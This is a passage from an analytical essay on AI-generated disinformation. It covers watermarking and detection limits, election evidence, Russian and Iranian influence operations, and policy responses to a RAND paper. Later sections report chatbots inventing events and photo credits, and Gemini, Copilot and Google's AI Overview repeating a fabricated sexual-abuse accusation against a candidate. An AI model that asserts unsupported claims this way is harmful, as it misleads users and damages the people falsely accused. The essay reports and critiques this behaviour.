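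Watermarks are better developed for images than for text, because a picture has far more places to hide a signal than a paragraph. Researchers have proved that a determined person can remove any watermark that works by making small changes to an image's pixels, but schemes that shape the picture from the start of its generation may be more secure. Researchers have studied audio and video watermarks less.

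If people can forge a company's watermark and put it on material its model never made, the watermark no longer reliably shows where material came from, and the company may be blamed for someone else's fake. Developers can make forgery harder by keeping the detector private, but users then have to trust whoever holds it and may need a different detector for every company. A public detector is easier to use at scale, but it also lets an attacker test forgeries until one passes.

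Most watermarks come from extra software that runs alongside the model. Anyone with their own copy of the model and its code can leave that software out, so watermarks mainly identify output from companies that choose or are required to use them.

### Detection

Detectors look for traces AI leaves, such as shadows that don't match the light or invisible statistical patterns in the pixels. They usually produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to call something AI-made. A simple calculation supports Chandra's doubts about relying on such scores.

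A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1 per cent are AI-made. If its detector catches 95 per cent of the AI-made posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 9,500 AI-made posts and 49,500 others. Removing every flagged post would delete about five genuine posts for every AI-made one, and would delete harmless AI pictures along with deceptive ones.

How often a detector's flags are right depends on how common AI-made content is in the material it examines. If a fact-checker used the same detector on a set of suspicious clips, half of them AI-made, 95 per cent of its flags would be right. Detectors are therefore much better suited to helping an analyst with a doubtful recording than to screening everything people post.

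Real detectors perform worse than this imaginary one. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra (not the RAND paper's Bilva Chandra), Lee and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. They then used it to test detectors that had done extremely well on older academic datasets, many of which contained outdated or obvious fakes.

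The performance measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, and no open-source detector exceeded 0.58 without further training.

Extra training on part of the new collection helped the open-source detectors, but their accuracy on images still ranged only from 61 to 69 per cent, against 82 per cent for the best commercial detector, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025). About 61 per cent of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored roughly as well as the weakest of these open-source detectors. If a detector were right 82 per cent of the time about both AI-made and other posts on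 the imaginary platform, only about 4 per cent of the posts it flagged would be AI-made.

The collection is harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The analysts who labelled it still disagreed less than 10 per cent of the time, and Nuria Chandra and colleagues argue that software should therefore reach at least 90 per cent accuracy. No commercial system did so in their tests, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes in a review of the field. That paper presents a new detector, so its authors have some interest in stressing the gap, but other studies also found it.

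*Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which is particularly relevant to elections, tested detectors from universities, government and industry on political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all of them struggled, especially with video, and simple changes to a file could cause errors. The drop in accuracy in the Facebook contest was evidently an early example of a lasting problem. Detectors learn to recognize patterns from the generators in their training data, so they are less reliable on output from new generators with different patterns.

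Chatbots are even worse detectors, yet people increasingly ask them whether a picture is real. Most of the chatbots in the Brennan tests failed to recognise AI images, sometimes including images they had made themselves. Some made up an event that the picture supposedly showed and credited the picture to a real photographer.

People can't make up for this by looking carefully. In Das's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 per cent, close to the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

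Text detectors, like watermarks, work poorly on short passages. NIST cites several studies in which detectors did little better than chance on them. With samples of about 750 words, AUC rose to about 0.9, and the best detectors stayed near 0.8 or above after paraphrasing. Detectors also wrongly label English text as AI-made more often when the writer is not a native speaker. If a platform used them to find foreign propaganda accounts, many of the accounts it wrongly flagged would therefore belong to ordinary foreign users.

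### Whether to require these tools

NIST's assessment and Ball's study appeared within about a month of each other in late 2024, and they largely agree on the technology. Both explain that editing can destroy a text watermark, that code is easy to modify once its developers release it, and that C2PA data is easy to lose and possible to falsify. Both also warn that a technical label may give people false confidence. NIST adds that in one study, people who saw incomplete or invalid provenance information trusted even honest media less than if they had seen none.

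They differ on how to respond. NIST thinks the tools work best in combination. For instance, a company could put a durable watermark inside an image and attach a signed record with more detail for anyone who receives it intact. NIST also expects many of the techniques to work better if adoption is widespread and coordinated, and it supports international standards to bring that about. It doesn't say whether governments should make them compulsory.

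Ball thinks it is too early for broad mandates, which he says create "the illusion of safety but not the reality of it". His main example is AB 3211, a California bill that failed in 2024 despite support from OpenAI. It would have required "difficult to remove" watermarks on all AI-generated content without defining the phrase. Websites with more than two million users in the state would have had to label both synthetic and nonsynthetic content, which no existing method can do reliably. Developers would also have had to supply detection tools and test them against attack, which would be a heavy burden for a graduate student who maintains an open-source model. A law that names one standard could also keep companies from moving to a better one.

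He would rather punish people who distribute deepfakes with malicious intent, and require large platforms to decide on victims' removal requests within a fixed time, such as ten business days. He would limit compulsory detection to documents that people submit to courts and state agencies under penalty of perjury. Officials would treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, not as proof. This approach suits the technology because such documents are often long enough to carry a watermark, and the investigation guards against false alarms. Detection would still miss anyone who used a model that doesn't watermark its output.

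Ball's case is strongest against laws that require platforms to classify everything people post, because the base-rate problem makes many errors almost unavoidable. It is weaker against a narrow requirement that large AI companies mark the images their own tools produce, because nobody has to guess where those images came from. Gemini's improvement in the Brennan tests also suggests that the marks help when software reads them.

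## The record since: campaigns, elections, laws and reception

People had used generative AI to deceive the public before the RAND paper came out. In May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, partly through accounts with paid verification badges. US share prices dipped for a few minutes, until the local fire department said there had been no explosion. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording. The Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that the existing law on robocalls covers AI voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. Biden still won the primary, as a write-in candidate, and nobody has shown how many people stayed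 home because of the call.

### The 2024 elections

Many experts had expected far worse from the rest of 2024. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* concluded that AI had affected public information less than they had expected, although fakes did appear. Three weeks before the US vote, the Atlantic Council (2024) described an emerging consensus that AI would mainly make existing threats more common in the short term, and compared the risk to a cancer rather than a heart attack.

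Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that the fears were exaggerated. AI made up a small part of nearly all the counts they collected from around the world. In India, researchers found AI-made content in about 1 per cent of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. The News Literacy Project found that AI was involved in about 6 per cent of the US election misinformation it tracked, and that pictures and quotations taken out of context were much more common. Meta said AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's major elections.

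People who argue that AI fakes can sway elections most often cite Slovakia's 2023 election. Two days before the vote, a fake recording in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay reply that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain both the result and the clip's popularity.

Their explanation for the low numbers applies to the flooding that Helmus feared. Extra falsehoods do harm only if people see them and find them persuasive, and attention is scarce. The internet already held more low-quality material than anyone could read. The people who consume most of it tend to seek it out, while most others get their news from a few sources they trust. Persuading people is difficult even for someone who can pay for their attention. In one US field experiment, about 1.7 million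 persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

These counts are limited, though, because fact-checkers choose what to check and can count only the AI content they recognise. A percentage of checked items also doesn't show how many people saw each one. Simon and Altay acknowledge that the data are poor, and claim only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections. They add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the results would have differed visibly from the polls. That is a good argument against a large effect, but a shift of half a point could decide a close race and would be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error.

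### Campaigns since then

The clearest evidence that AI helps real propagandists comes from DCWeekly, a website that BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site's output doubled after its operators adopted generative AI, without becoming less persuasive, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The GPT-3 experiment had suggested that AI could save labour in this way, and this study observed it in an actual campaign, though it does not show that the site's readership also doubled.

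AI companies can see how propagandists use their products, so their reports are good evidence of use but weaker evidence of reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign ran a sham research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), it recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and they did much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents, but they mainly used it to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence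 Operations* (2026).

Antoniuk reports that some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own reports to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate.

The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real outlets published under the false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). They also generated social media comments in bulk, but these seem to have attracted little attention. The articles spread further because editors accepted them, an old route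 for propaganda. A third campaign promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel and had an elaborate website and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. It apparently reached few people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

From early September 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections in November, fabricated clips aimed at American voters appeared on X, showing Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said that Russia had mounted a campaign to discredit candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The view counts on such posts are unreliable. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding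 that Russian operators were using bots to inflate them.

The best-documented fake of the campaign appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. In the video, a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It received more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Many of those views may have come from bots.

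Hany Farid, a specialist in deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the video. Darren Linvill of Clemson linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian network, partly because accounts that shared it had shared the network's earlier material. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. A cruder video from the same period imitated a newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. It attributed invented allegations to Haya Akbik, a real former intern of his, who said it had damaged both their reputations.

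The Talarico story then spread through AI answers, a route that Posard and colleagues had not discussed. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat its accusation of sexual abuse. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot did, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The AI Overview above Google's search results also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the matter.

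Chatbots rarely endorsed election falsehoods in the Brennan Center and ISD tests, but those tests used familiar myths. Nobody had yet published a good rebuttal of the Talarico story, so a chatbot that searched the web would find mostly the accusation. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers to questions about thinly covered topics. The organisation chose topics where it expected the problem, so the figure does not apply to chatbots' answers in general.

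According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, chatbots can bring such claims to a much broader audience than social media posts. That is possible, since about half of American adults use chatbots, but nobody has published figures on how many people asked about Talarico. Someone who asks whether he faces an accusation has probably already heard of one, so the chatbots may have confirmed the rumour more often than they introduced it.

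### Attention, opinions and votes

Clemson researchers measured how much attention the Storm-1516 network gets. Two of them, Patrick Warren and Linvill, described the study to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The network invents a story, gets influencers to spread it, and waits for ordinary users to repeat it without knowing its origin. The team followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, including a villa, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

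These details made the stories easy to track. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before, and the story is hard to repeat without using the name. The researchers could therefore count posts on X that contained both names and compare the number with that from the weeks before the story appeared. On average, the false story took up about 8 per cent of all discussion of Zelenskyy in the week after its release.

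That is a large share for an invented story. But a count of posts includes those that mocked or corrected the story, and it doesn't show whether anyone believed it or separate AI's contribution from the influencers'. Linvill thinks the network mainly wants to change what people talk about, partly because politicians may mistake a noisy conversation for public opinion. JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

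Simon and Altay's argument therefore still holds for votes. None of the 2026 evidence shows that an AI fake changed an election result, or measures how many opinions one changed. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, notes that the effect on the midterms is hard to determine, partly because a campaign may be trying to weaken support for Ukraine rather than defeat a candidate.

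The RAND paper's argument about exposure has weakened. It predicted that trusted sources would shield most people from falsehoods, but the Iranian operators got their articles into real publications, and Google's search page repeated the Talarico claim. The paper did allow that AI content might matter more in data voids. The Talarico case suggests that such voids can open in a prominent race shortly before election day, when there is little time to fill them.

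### What became of the policy options

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring marks on AI content. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must mark the output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for satire and art. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving tools already on sale until February 2027 to add the marks, but negotiators reportedly settled on 2 December 2026. The marking rule resembles the narrow requirement that best withstands Ball's objections, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces deception.

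In the United States, by contrast, the voluntary commitments of 2023 carried no penalties. That October, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to study how to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, and calling for guidance on labelling the government's own material. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST had already published the assessment that the order requested, so the technical work remained available. But Chandra's plan depended on Congress turning NIST's standards into law, and binding rules on labels have come from states such as California instead.

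Congress did act on pornographic deepfakes with the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The law does not give victims a new right to sue. Civil liberties groups also object that it has few safeguards against false requests. A platform may delete lawful material rather than risk a penalty for acting too slowly.

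Laws against election deepfakes have faced the constitutional problem that Helmus described in 2022. California passed two in September 2024. One banned people from distributing deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice, challenged both laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban because it violated the First Amendment, and the platform requirement because it conflicted with Section 230. A federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's law the same year, but it ruled on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the law is compatible with free speech.

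Even a law that survives in court may cover very little. Texas prohibits deceptive deepfakes only in state races and within 30 days of the vote, according to Common Dreams. The law did not apply to a deepfake advertisement in Talarico's race for the US Senate, or to one that Senate Republicans had released in March. A bill to remove the 30-day limit and require disclosure failed in the legislature. The fake student video appeared two weeks before election day, within the time limit, but it also concerned a federal race. Its makers were probably in Russia, where Texas would have struggled to prosecute them.

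The US government has also dismantled much of its system for exposing foreign campaigns. It closed the State Department unit that tracked foreign disinformation, as Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) recounts. It also dismantled the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and a similar task force at the FBI. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of ISD told Drozdiak. The administration argued that the work of these offices curtailed free speech.

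This is nearly the opposite of the public warnings that Posard and colleagues recommended. In earlier elections, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly identified some videos as Russian. The agency did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos, and reporters relied on academics instead. Much of what the public learned about US intelligence on the wider campaign came from members of Congress and anonymous officials. Outside researchers can do part of what the government used to do, but they don't have access to classified intelligence.

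### Reception of the RAND paper

Little public evidence links the RAND paper to any of this. Several measures that resemble its options came before it. The White House obtained its voluntary commitments and issued the executive order in 2023, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, a month before the paper appeared. The Take It Down Act and California's election laws came later, but the paper surveyed proposals already in circulation, so a resemblance to a later law is not evidence of influence.

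RAND's catalogue entry for the paper also appears in Policy Commons, a database of policy publications, which makes the paper easier for officials to find but doesn't show that any of them used it. NIST's draft report on synthetic content, released on 29 April 2024, names Chandra in its acknowledgments. She co-wrote the RAND paper and was already NIST's senior AI policy adviser, so the acknowledgment shows her involvement in federal work on the subject but not that NIST drew on the paper. The draft came out only 13 days after the RAND paper, so NIST had probably written most of it before the RAND paper appeared.

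The paper is also missing from the roughly two dozen sources that Simon and Altay name for the six alarming arguments they set out to answer. Those arguments include more plentiful misinformation, more convincing fakes and the liar's dividend. Helmus and Chandra had raised similar concerns in their papers for RAND, but neither is named as a source.

Think tanks often reach officials through private briefings, which citations would not reveal, so the paper may have had readers who left no record. Still, few citations are unsurprising for a short commentary with no new data or specific recommendations, since legislators can cite the original experiment for evidence and other sources for proposals.
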